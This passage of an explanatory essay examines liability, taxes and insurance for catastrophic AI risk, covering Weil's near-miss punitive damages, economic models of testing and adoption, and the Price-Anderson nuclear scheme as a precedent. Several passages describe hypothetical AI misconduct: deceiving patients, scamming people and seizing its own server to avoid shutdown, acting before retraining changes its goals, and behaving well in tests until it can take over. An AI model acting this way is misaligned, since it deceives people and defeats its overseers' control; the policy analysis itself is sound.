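He also gives reasons to expect warning shots. Some AIs will have narrow goals, like the one in the clinical trial, and will have no reason to avoid getting caught once they have achieved them. Others may attempt a takeover and fail. Such an AI might scam people online to gather resources and seize the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. An AI that could wait might still act early, despite poor odds of success, because it expects further training to change its goals.

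Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that the scheme covers only AIs that are misaligned enough to do harm but not quite capable enough to get away with it. Weil answered that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one probably would, and a company doesn't know beforehand which kind it has built. This reply is weaker for more capable AIs, because their attempts to do harm should fail less often. The scheme would therefore become less effective as the possible harm grew. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil wrote that he saw no strong reason to think warning shots unlikely. If such a reason emerged, he would consider a backstop such as requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

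### Companies that suppress the warnings

A company could also respond to the threat of punitive damages by preventing the warning shots without reducing the catastrophic risk. It might forbid its AI to deal with patients, or add a filter that catches small frauds, and the AI would be no less likely to seize control later. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this.

His formula provides some protection. If a company makes near misses rarer without reducing N, CT falls and the award for each remaining near miss rises to compensate. Weil notes one exception, which is that a company that eliminated payable accidents altogether would owe nothing. The limit on what a company can pay creates a much larger gap. Take the $2 billion risk again, and a company that can lose at most $100 billion:

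| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages owed | Amount the company can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 2% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion | $100 billion | $100 million |

Suppressing warnings doesn't reduce the company's expected punitive damages until the chance of a near miss falls below 2%. Below that, each halving of the chance halves the expected payment, although the world is no safer. With N at $81 billion, suppression reduces the expected payment once the chance falls below 81%. If courts take Weil's shortcut and estimate CT from the harm actually done, any reduction in the chance reduces the expected payment.

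Some measures that prevent near misses will reduce the larger risk too. An AI that never deceives patients may also be less likely to deceive its developers. The elasticity is meant to capture this effect, but nobody has measured it for any AI system.

### Juries and one-in-a-million odds

Weil would have experts estimate N using model evaluations, which test what an AI can do and tends to do. For each route to catastrophe, one set of evaluations would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, and another the probability that a capable system would take it. If there is a 1% chance that a model could design a pandemic virus, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would do so if it could, that route adds a 1 in a million risk. The sum over all the routes is a lower bound, because the testers won't have thought of everything. Weil would also count signs such as deception, power-seeking,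 resistance to shutdown and a capacity for self-modification as evidence of risk. Several of these are among Hanson's conditions, but Weil wouldn't attach a fixed multiplier to them.

It's hard to see how a jury could get such odds right. A 1 in a million event probably wouldn't show up in 100,000 tests. If one side's expert puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million and the other side's at 1 in 100,000, their estimates imply damages of $8 billion and $800 billion. Companies may also avoid running tests whose results could be used against them, a general problem with liability that Ramakrishnan stresses. Weil's definition of N discourages this a little, because it includes risks that a company should have known about. But a jury would then have to guess the results of tests that nobody ran.

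Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate. A company deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award, so errors in both directions cancel out as long as juries aren't biased. This argument fails for large risks, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $8 billion or $152 billion. The average award is still $80 billion, but a company with $100 billion would pay either $8 billion or $100 billion, an average of $54 billion.

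Weil's better reply is that any policy to reduce AI risk, including regulation, depends on an estimate of how large the risk is. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, and he thinks a jury has an advantage because it has seen how a particular system failed. He also wants N to reflect only what a reasonable company would have believed when it trained or released the system, so the accident should count only as evidence of risks the company should have seen. Jurors who have just heard from the victims may find it hard to keep to that distinction.

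### Developers who don't believe in the risk

Liability relies on the company's own judgement, so it may not work if that judgement is wrong. Weil's example on AXRP was Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who didn't take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Weil would require insurance so that a more cautious party, the insurer, is involved. He admits that if a system looks safe on all the available evidence and then kills everyone, no policy short of a ban would have helped.

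Even without insurance, a developer that doubts its AI could end the world might respond to punitive damages if it believes that the AI could defraud someone and that a jury might then award $2 billion. But such a developer would try to prevent frauds and win over juries, and would see no point in spending money to prevent the catastrophe itself.

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, goes further and counts disagreement about AI risk as a reason to prefer liability. He argues that regulators need some consensus on the danger before they can act, while liability adjusts to the harm that actually occurs. This argument holds for compensatory damages but is much less convincing for his punitive damages, because a jury has to take a side on the probabilities that experts dispute in order to calculate N.

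Trout, an independent researcher, expects courts' estimates of the link between small harms and large ones to vary widely from case to case and to leave out much of what experts know. He calls the resulting signal to companies "very oblique and noisy". In the clinical trial example, the company learns what it owes only when a court rules, possibly years after it released the AI, and the award is a single sum that doesn't show which precaution would have been worth taking. Experts arguing over elasticity in court would have to discuss which precautions matter, so companies could learn something from the evidence, though they would learn it late.

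Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee before each training run, based on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The fee would give a company a definite price to weigh against the cost of a precaution, but the experts would still have to estimate a one-in-a-million risk, and do so before the system existed. Weil prefers lawsuits to taxes on AI because he doubts that anyone can tell in advance which systems are dangerous.

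## Economic models of liability, testing and taxes

Hanson and Weil both propose charging a company more after smaller accidents to make up for what it couldn't pay after a catastrophe. Several economists have formally modeled AI developers that can't pay for the worst outcomes, and most conclude that a government also has to act before release.

### Testing combined with liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe a developer that chooses how novel an AI product to build. They have revised the paper several times, and its best-known result comes from the January 2024 version. In that version, more novel products are worth more to users, but their side effects on everyone else are harder to predict. In the first period, the developer either releases the product to everybody or tests it on a tiny group, which reveals exactly how much harm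 it would do. In the second, it releases the product or withdraws it. The developer is a monopolist and charges users everything the product is worth to them, so its revenue equals the benefit to users.

Here B is that revenue, h is the harm to each household and N is the number of households. The developer suffers the same harm as one household and ignores the harm to the households, so after a test it releases the product if B is greater than h. Society gains only if B is greater than (N + 1)h, the total harm to the households and the developer.

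If a product worth $10 billion has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of costing 100 million households $2,000 each, or $200 billion in total, its expected harm is $20 billion. That is more than it is worth, so society shouldn't release it untested. Testing is worthwhile because there is a 90% chance that the product is safe.

But mandatory testing alone isn't enough. A developer that learned its product would cause $200 billion of harm would release it anyway, since it would earn $10 billion and lose $2,000.

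A regulator could block that release by requiring approval after the test, but the developer would still choose what to build. One design might be worth $10 billion and do $1 billion of harm, while a more novel one might be worth $11 billion and do $8 billion of harm. The regulator would approve either, because each does more good than harm. Society would gain $9 billion from the first and only $3 billion from the second, but the developer would build the second because it brings in more revenue.

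Liability corrects that choice, because the developer would keep $9 billion from the first design and $3 billion from the second. If the developer could pay any amount, liability would lead it to make every decision correctly, including whether to test. Guerreiro and colleagues then suppose that it can't pay more than its revenue. This limit does no damage once a test has revealed the harm. A developer that knows its product will do $200 billion of harm expects to lose all $10 billion of its revenue and suffer some of the harm itself, so it withdraws the product. But the limit makes it profitable to release the product without testing, because the developer has a 90% chance of keeping $10 billion and otherwise keeps nothing. It therefore expects to make $9 billion from a release that society expects to lose $10 billion on.

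The proposed solution is to require the test and hold the developer liable, without requiring anyone's approval. The test requirement stops the developer from gambling on an untested release, and liability gives it a reason to act on the result and build the better design. The remaining drawback is that products safe enough for immediate release have to wait. If testing takes up a small part of a product's life, the outcome is close to optimal.

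### Harms that a test can't reveal

These assumptions suit a social media product that polarises voters better than they suit a runaway AI. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, so a test on a few people is almost harmless. A runaway AI might do its damage inside a laboratory, before it had any customers. The test would also wrongly indicate that the AI was safe if it was clever enough to behave well until it was confident of winning.

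The developer must also be able to withdraw the product. In a separate analysis of irreversible releases without testing, Guerreiro and colleagues find that a limit on how novel a product may be is enough to reach the best outcome. Such a limit is closer to the licences and pauses that Hanson hoped to avoid.

Finally, the model assumes that a court survives to collect the damages. Without one, the developer would still refuse to release a product it knew would kill everyone, since it would die too. The problem arises when the chance of such a disaster is small. Weil's example on AXRP was a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $80 billion for the world but only $10 for each person who works there.

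Guerreiro and colleagues changed their recommendation in September 2024, after allowing for tests that leave some doubt and for developers who are more optimistic than everyone else. A further version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that, under these assumptions, liability limited to revenue fails even after a test. Suppose the $10 billion product passes but still has a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, twice what the product is worth. The developer goes ahead because its expected payment is only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million.

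A Pigouvian tax charges people or companies for the harm their activities do to others. If the government charged the expected $20 billion before release, the tax would take all the developer's revenue and the developer would withdraw the product. As Shavell's work suggests, a tax in advance therefore leads to the right release decision where liability doesn't. It works less well at the testing stage, because a developer that already expects to lose all its revenue from a risky test pays little more for a larger test and learns more from it, so it tests on too many people.

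Unlike liability, a tax based on the regulator's estimate of the risk also restrains developers who underrate it. But the right tax on testing depends on what the developer believes. An optimist overrates the chance that a test will lead to a profitable release and should pay more, so developers would pretend to be pessimists to lower their tax. Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend mandatory testing followed by approval, which reaches the best outcome in their 2026 model.

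This reverses their earlier finding about approval, partly because the set-up changed. In the September 2024 version, the developer could respond to the approval rule by building something too risky, so approval fell short of the best outcome. In the 2026 version, the developer has already designed its product and can't respond that way.

The 2026 model also evaluates every policy using society's beliefs about the risk, so it assumes the regulator is right. If Hanson is right that people exaggerate the danger of foom, requiring approval would keep good products off the market, and the model wouldn't count the loss. Weil sees disagreement about the risk as a reason to prefer liability, while Guerreiro and colleagues see it as a reason to prefer approval. They do accept that liability works well if developers know much more than regulators but mostly agree with them about the risk, and courts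 can enforce the damages.

### Delaying adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. People learn about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers their estimate of the risk.

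In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%. Damage in each affected sector is between one and five times its output, and half the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot stop using it. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new one grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

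A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result holds only when damages are large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman derive a yearly tax on use that would correct this:

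τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

- μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- (δ − γ)Q is the yearly damage that falls on people other than the company.
- ρ − g is the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. Dividing by it turns a growing yearly loss into a single sum.

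For a sector that each year does damage to others worth twice its output, the paper's figures and a 4% discount rate give a starting tax of 71% of output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and five times output if it grows by 3.8%. An error of about one percentage point in the growth forecast can therefore raise a heavy tax to a level that acts as a ban.

A single tax rate for every sector may also fail, because it can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. A social media platform might profit from disinformation that does great harm to democracy, so it would still be among the first to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a better record, and possibly taxing its use in the rest.

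The models leave out taxes charged after a disaster, partly because the threat to collect them may not be credible. By then companies have stopped using the technology wherever they can, so collecting the tax would no longer change what they do. The same doubt applies to liability if a government would rather rescue a ruined AI company than collect from it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on learning about the danger without using the technology. The economist Joshua Gans assumed that people learn through use, and found that faster adoption can then be better if it is reversible. The damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's example is also a loss of output that the economy survives rather than extinction, although they based their 20% on a survey in which AI experts put existential risk at about 10%.

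### Other models from 2025 and 2026

One recent model supports part of the case for near-miss damages. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, *The Economic Journal*, 2026) considers AI products that cause ordinary accidents and also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. In the model, charging companies more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can make society better off, even if it reduces research, because it discourages them from giving their products too much autonomy.

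But the effect on safety research depends on the kind of research. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of research that makes a product safer in general, but not of research aimed only at the extreme risk. Chen and Hua find that regulation limiting that risk can do better. Liability probably falls short because research aimed only at the extreme risk doesn't prevent the ordinary accidents for which the company pays. In Weil's terms, the two harms have a low elasticity, and an expert who worked only on preventing an AI takeover would save the company little in damages.

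*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI, in which a company loses as much if its rival destroys the world as if it does so itself. The cost of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the company's decision to go first. Damages due after an extinction don't help, so the proposed remedy is to make the company set money aside before deployment, perhaps in escrow, and forfeit it if the AI proves unsafe. If deployment costs $10 billion and has a 10% chance of catastrophe, setting aside $100 billion adds an expected loss of $10 billion, which doubles the prize needed to make going first worthwhile.

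This should work for disasters that the owners survive. For extinction, the calculation overstates the deterrent, because the owners wouldn't be alive to bear the loss of their stake. Their only real cost would be not having the use of the $100 billion beforehand. A nonrefundable tax costs the company money whatever happens later.

Much other new work concerns ordinary harm. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) studies medical advice and notes that developers can design the records that later determine their liability. That would also be a problem for near-miss damages, since a company could keep records that make its near misses look harmless.

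### A tax on misalignment

Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax and likes Pigouvian taxes in general, but he told AXRP that AI differs from carbon in two ways. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can measure emissions and tax them. AI has no comparable unit to tax. Also, someone who loses a house to a flood can't show whose emissions caused it and would have to sue the whole world, whereas a victim of AI harm can often point to a particular system and its developer. In a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI, Weil adds that AI harms won't be perfectly traceable.

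An AI tax would have to be based on something measurable, such as a model's size or the number of dangerous abilities it shows in tests. If two companies train models of the same size, and one creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm while the other creates a 1 in 10,000 chance, their expected harms are $1 billion and $100 million. A tax on size would charge both the same amount. It would give them a reason to build smaller models, but the careless company would save nothing by becoming as careful as the other.

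AI researchers use "alignment tax" for the extra money and time it takes to build a system that does what people want. Weil wants liability to act as a "misalignment tax" on unsafe systems, and hopes it would be larger than the alignment tax. He argues that if regulators could measure a system's risk before release, they could decide whether to allow it, though a tax might still help if they were unsure of the system's benefits. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly find that the best tax after testing is either zero or the developer's whole revenue, which amounts to approval or a ban.

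The case for a tax is strongest where no lawsuit could follow, as with an extinction that gives no warning. Victims of smaller harms may also be unable to prove which system hurt them, or may each lose too little to sue. A government can collect a tax without identifying a victim or culprit, and before anything goes wrong. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the revenue could pay for regulators. It could also pay for safety research. Weil concedes in a post for LawAI that liability alone doesn't solve the problem of funding such research, which benefits companies that didn't pay for it.

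Faivre and Cen list leakage among the drawbacks of a tax, because companies may move the taxed activity elsewhere. A country that taxes training may drive a laboratory abroad and still face the risk from its work. Liability has less of this problem if a country can make foreign developers pay for harm done on its territory, but that doesn't help with a global catastrophe.

A government could combine liability with a tax that covers only the harm the company wouldn't pay for. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula does this by subtracting γ, the damage the company already bears. The company in the earlier example, with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, would owe $900 million a year in tax, which is the expected harm of $1 billion minus the $100 million it already expects to pay in damages.

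Together, the tax and expected liability make the company pay for the full risk, but they don't guarantee that it will take precautions. The company could halve the risk for $200 million a year. If the regulator notices and halves the tax, the company saves $450 million in tax and $50 million in expected liability, so the precaution is worth buying. If the regulator can't tell that the risk has fallen and leaves the tax unchanged, the company saves only the $50 million, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. To set the tax well, the regulator would have to judge the company's precautions, which courts don't have to do under strict liability.

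## Nuclear power's insurance scheme as a precedent

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has provided a liability scheme in the United States for nuclear power plant accidents too large for the responsible company to pay for. Congress passed it because companies would not build reactors if a single accident could ruin them, and because Congress wanted money ready for the victims. In 2024, Trout proposed adapting the scheme to AI.

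### Three layers and a cap

The operator of a nuclear plant must first buy private insurance, which covers up to $500 million of harm to the public from each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share each policy. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

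If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country pay retrospective premiums. These are charges that every firm in an industry must pay after an accident at any one of them. Each reactor owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million, and a 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds up the layers:

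| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers' pool | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, $7.9 million each | $750 million |
| Total | | $16.3 billion |

Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so paying the full amount would take almost seven years. The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to compensate victims further, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

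In 1957 insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage, and the government promised another $500 million. Congress added the retrospective premiums in 1975. By November 1982 there were enough reactors for private coverage to exceed $560 million, which in effect ended the government's obligation for large reactors. This history comes from a draft of the NRC's 2021 report to Congress, attached to chairman Christopher Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021).

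The Act also channels claims to the operator. A victim can sue the supplier of a faulty valve, but the operator's policy covers anyone who contributed to the accident, except the federal government. Suppliers therefore don't need policies of their own, and insurers can commit more money to each site. After a severe release of radiation, defendants must waive most legal defences. Liability is then close to strict, because victims only have to prove their injury, its cost and its cause.

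Channelling doesn't reassure everyone. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times story reposted by nuclear-news, describes Japanese lenders who feared having to pay for a meltdown in Tennessee or Alabama. American officials had promised them that they wouldn't have to, but not in writing.

Robin Hanson's and Weil's proposals rely on punitive damages, which the Act forbids whenever the government would have to pay under an indemnity agreement. Courts disagree about whether the ban also applies in other cases. Insurers support the ban because punitive damages could give a few victims a windfall out of money that many others need.

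### What the scheme has paid

The scheme's largest test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, covered lost wages for more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Altogether, the insurers paid about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses such as legal costs.

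From 1957 to 2018 the pool paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, including some under policies the Act does not require. No accident has triggered the retrospective premiums, so the part of the scheme most relevant to catastrophes is untested.

A severe accident could also exceed the cap. In risk assessments for licence renewals, plant owners estimated that the worst accidents would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. A similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because owners would owe retrospective premiums for each of the three reactors. Earth Track, a critic of subsidies to the industry, says that the pool shrinks as reactors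 close.

### Whether insurance made reactors safer

If a company with one reactor causes $16.3 billion of damage, the insurers pay $500 million, the other owners pay $15.6 billion and the company pays $165.9 million, or about 1% of the damage. The other owners pay the same amount for each of their reactors. The prospect of losing its reactor and having to clean up the site gives the company a much stronger reason to be careful. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and expenses.

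Insurance premiums add little to the incentive for safety. Insurers consider a reactor's operating record, but its size and location usually affect the price most, and the owner can't easily change those once the plant is built. Insurers also put about three quarters of each premium into a reserve and refund part of it ten years later, depending on the whole industry's claims. This gives operators a stake in each other's safety, but the amount at stake on an average site premium is little more than $1 million a year.

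Inspections are a more plausible way for insurers to improve safety. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the pool's engineers visit plants and share recommendations. A second insurer, which the utilities own, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. Trout cites a 1996 book by Joseph Rees that found the institute very effective. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

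This is good evidence that the institute had power, but weaker evidence that insurance was responsible. Operators also faced government inspectors and a frightened public after Three Mile Island. Anthony Heyes, an economist then at the University of London, also found almost no hard evidence on whether the cap makes operators careless. In the magazine *Regulation* (2002), he quoted an expert witness in a Canadian lawsuit over a similar cap, who was sure that the cap raised the risk of an accident but thought nobody could estimate by how much.

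### Is the cap a subsidy?

The liability cap spares operators from having to insure themselves against larger accidents or bear the risk, and critics call the money this saves them a subsidy. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy by using the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's probability of a worst-case loss to infer the likelihood of accidents of every size in between. They arrived at $60 million a year per reactor before 1982 and $22 million after 1988, when Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion.

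Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied that the earlier paper had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22 million to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies instead and put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Across 95 reactors, these estimates total between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year.

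Heyes doesn't trust his own figure, because the method assumes that the insurer knows the true odds of an accident and set the premium accordingly. He thinks insurers, operators and economists are all equally ignorant of those odds. An insurer pricing an AI catastrophe would know even less, because it would have neither decades of operating records nor an agreed engineering model of how the accident happens.

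The industry's defenders deny that there is a subsidy. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that electricity prices include the cost of the coverage. That is true of the coverage operators buy, but critics object to the lack of coverage beyond that. A better defence is that victims may collect more from the pool than they would under unlimited liability, because a company with one reactor might go bankrupt long before it had paid $16.3 billion. In 2019, American reactor owners and insurers could provide more money for an accident than those of the next ten countries combined.

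This justifies the pool better than it justifies the cap. Congress could have kept the retrospective premiums and still made the responsible company pay whatever it could above them. Companies told Congress that they would not build or supply reactors without a limit, but Heyes argues that this is no reason to grant one. If a government wants to support nuclear power, he would prefer a cash subsidy, which doesn't weaken the incentive for safety. Congress has nevertheless kept the cap. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the NRC wanted a ten-year extension because new kinds of reactor were coming. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by forty years, to 2065.

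### Capped liability for AI developers

Trout would apply the same principles to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define these by the cost of the damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Unlike Robin Hanson, Trout wouldn't multiply the damages for near misses. Liability would be exclusive to the developer and capped.

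The cap would be well above what a developer could pay alone, and the developer would have to carry insurance. The premium gives it a reason to guard against losses larger than its own assets. Trout also expects premiums to restrain companies that underestimate the danger. The company that underestimates it most is likely to move fastest and succeed, but an insurer would charge that company based on an outside estimate of the danger.

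This works only if the cap is high enough. Trout gives $200 billion as an example of a level above which raising the cap would probably make companies do less business rather than take more care. The company in the earlier example has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm and could halve that chance for $200 million a year. With a $200 billion cap, its fair premium is $200 million. The precaution would reduce both the premium and the insurer's expected claims by only $100 million, so the company still declines it and the insurer has no reason to insist. If premiums are fair, the precaution saves the company money only when the cap exceeds $400 billion. Trout notes that insurers charge extra for uncertain risks, which would help, but with a $200 billion cap the premium would have to be double the fair price for the company to break even.

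It's also unclear who would sell $200 billion of cover. That is 400 times the $500 million per site that nuclear insurers offer after almost seventy years with few large claims. Under the Act, other reactor owners provide nearly all the rest of the cover for a nuclear accident. Trout expects AI insurers to form a pool, as nuclear insurers did, and to inspect developers and pay for safety research.

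Exclusive liability fits reactors better than AI. The Act channels claims to the company that runs the reactor, while Trout would channel them to the company that made the AI. When a developer runs its own model, these are the same company. But if a customer downloads a model and strips out its safeguards, the developer alone would pay for any harm. Trout argues that users can do less to prevent harm as AI becomes more autonomous. This argument is reasonable for an AI that escapes everyone's control, but not for one that helps somebody build a weapon.

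An AI developer also has less of its own property at risk than a reactor owner. A meltdown destroys the reactor, but after an AI causes a disaster the developer may still have its data centres, staff and other models. The risk of losing their own property is probably reactor owners' strongest incentive to be careful, and it could be much weaker for AI developers.

### The government as insurer

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government cover harms too large for any insurance pool, in return for the fee on each training run. He argues that the government already carries this risk, because after a disaster it could not credibly refuse to help the victims or rescue an important industry, so it may as well charge for the coverage. The fee works like a Pigouvian tax, so it would make the $200 million precaution worth buying if taking the precaution lowered the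 fee in line with the risk.

Earlier government guarantees have not been priced this way. The NRC used to set its fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. The government covers all liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, for contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The prospect of damages therefore gives them no reason to be careful, so the law relies on fines for safety violations and criminal penalties for employees and directors who knowingly break the rules.

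To set a better price, officials would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster and take its probability from Trout's survey of experts and developers. Respondents would be paid under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which is meant to reward honest answers. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if respondents predict on average that 20% will put the risk above 1 in 1,000, and 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others privately think, so they expect others to underestimate how common it is. Honesty is therefore the best strategy if most other people are honest.

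A developer would have a much larger incentive to understate the risk and lower its fee. Trout would therefore ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers might still exaggerate the risk to raise their rivals' fees, which is one reason he wants the great majority of respondents to be independent experts. The method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so experts who share the same mistake would still get paid.

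Trout's sample survey question has experts estimate how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. A fee based only on that estimate would repeat the fault he finds in the nuclear fees, because a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by training the same model more carefully. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each company's precautions, and the experts would have to know about them.

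He would spend some of the revenue on safety research, favouring projects that several developers support. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the matching formula he recommends would raise its total funding to $16 million. A project that received $4 million from a single developer would get no match.

Trout admits in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. The fee could still deter, but it would be a tax with no insurance behind it. It would come to $80 billion for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and $8 trillion for one with a one-in-10,000 chance, which amounts to a ban.

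### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, instead proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for it, the others would cover the shortfall. He bases this on the state funds that charge surviving insurers when another insurer fails, but the idea closely resembles retrospective premiums. Unlike a reactor owner, the responsible developer would normally have to use up its own assets first. The others would pay according to their riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

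The company responsible still can't lose more than it has, so any further reason for care has to come from its rivals. Suppose there are five developers, each with $100 billion to lose, and one of them is considering the $200 million precaution. Halving the 0.1% risk saves each of the five $50 million a year in expected losses, or $250 million in total, so they all come out ahead if they split the cost equally. With only three developers, the total would be $150 million, and the precaution would not be worth buying.

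The rivals would have to reach an agreement, and each would prefer the others to pay. Friedman expects developers to negotiate audits and share safety tools, and would exempt such deals from antitrust law if necessary. Utilities find such cooperation easier because many serve different regions and lose little by showing each other their procedures, whereas AI developers would be opening their work to companies competing for the same customers. But AI developers would have more reason to try, because they could lose everything, while a reactor's owner pays only about 1% of the cost of an accident at someone else's reactor.

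Sharing liability also creates a danger that one company's accident will bankrupt the others. Congress limits the yearly premium to protect the other reactor owners from this, and the NRC estimated in a draft report that the companies it examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor. A $1 trillion AI accident would bankrupt all five developers, including the careful ones, and still leave half the damage unpaid.

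Friedman worries about bankrupting even the company responsible for the harm if, for example, it is close to a breakthrough in safety. He considers making the other companies pay before its money runs out, but then it would have less to lose from carelessness. To limit this problem, he suggests treating their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay.

A government would also have to decide which developers belong to the group. Even for reactors, which are easy to count, the Act's boundary has odd results. It exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from retrospective premiums, so a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing, while a single 100-megawatt reactor could owe $165.9 million. A threshold based on computing power would similarly reward developers for staying just below it. American law also might not reach developers abroad.

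Price-Anderson also depends on the other reactors continuing to earn money after an accident. If an AI catastrophe led governments to shut down similar systems everywhere, the surviving developers would lose much of their value just when they owed money for the damage.

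## Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Hanson, Weil and Trout would all require AI developers to buy insurance before anything goes wrong, so that victims depend less on what money the company has left afterwards. According to CSIS, so would Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who fears an AI catastrophe. Compulsory insurance is also meant to prevent accidents, since an insurer that must pay for them has a reason to prevent them. Supporters hope insurers would do much of a regulator's work.

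### How an insurer regulates

Insurers have several ways to make customers more careful. They can charge less to those who take precautions, and make every customer pay the first part of a loss. They can inspect a factory, or put a device in a car to record how its owner drives. They can refuse to insure anyone who doesn't meet a safety standard, or to pay a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. American car insurers also developed crash tests long before the government did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

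In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout collects such examples and asks when insurance reduces harm overall. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He says that he completed the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

Insurance creates moral hazard, because people take less care when someone else will pay for their accidents. It makes the world safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. In Trout's model, that can happen only where customers were already taking too little care. If a company paid for all the harm it did and judged the risks correctly, an insurer could not improve on its decisions.

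The evidence Trout cites is mixed. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Another found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers careless. Pollution insurance seems to reduce large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it sometimes makes small, frequent ones worse. This is partly because insurers concentrate on the customers who could cost them most. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest.

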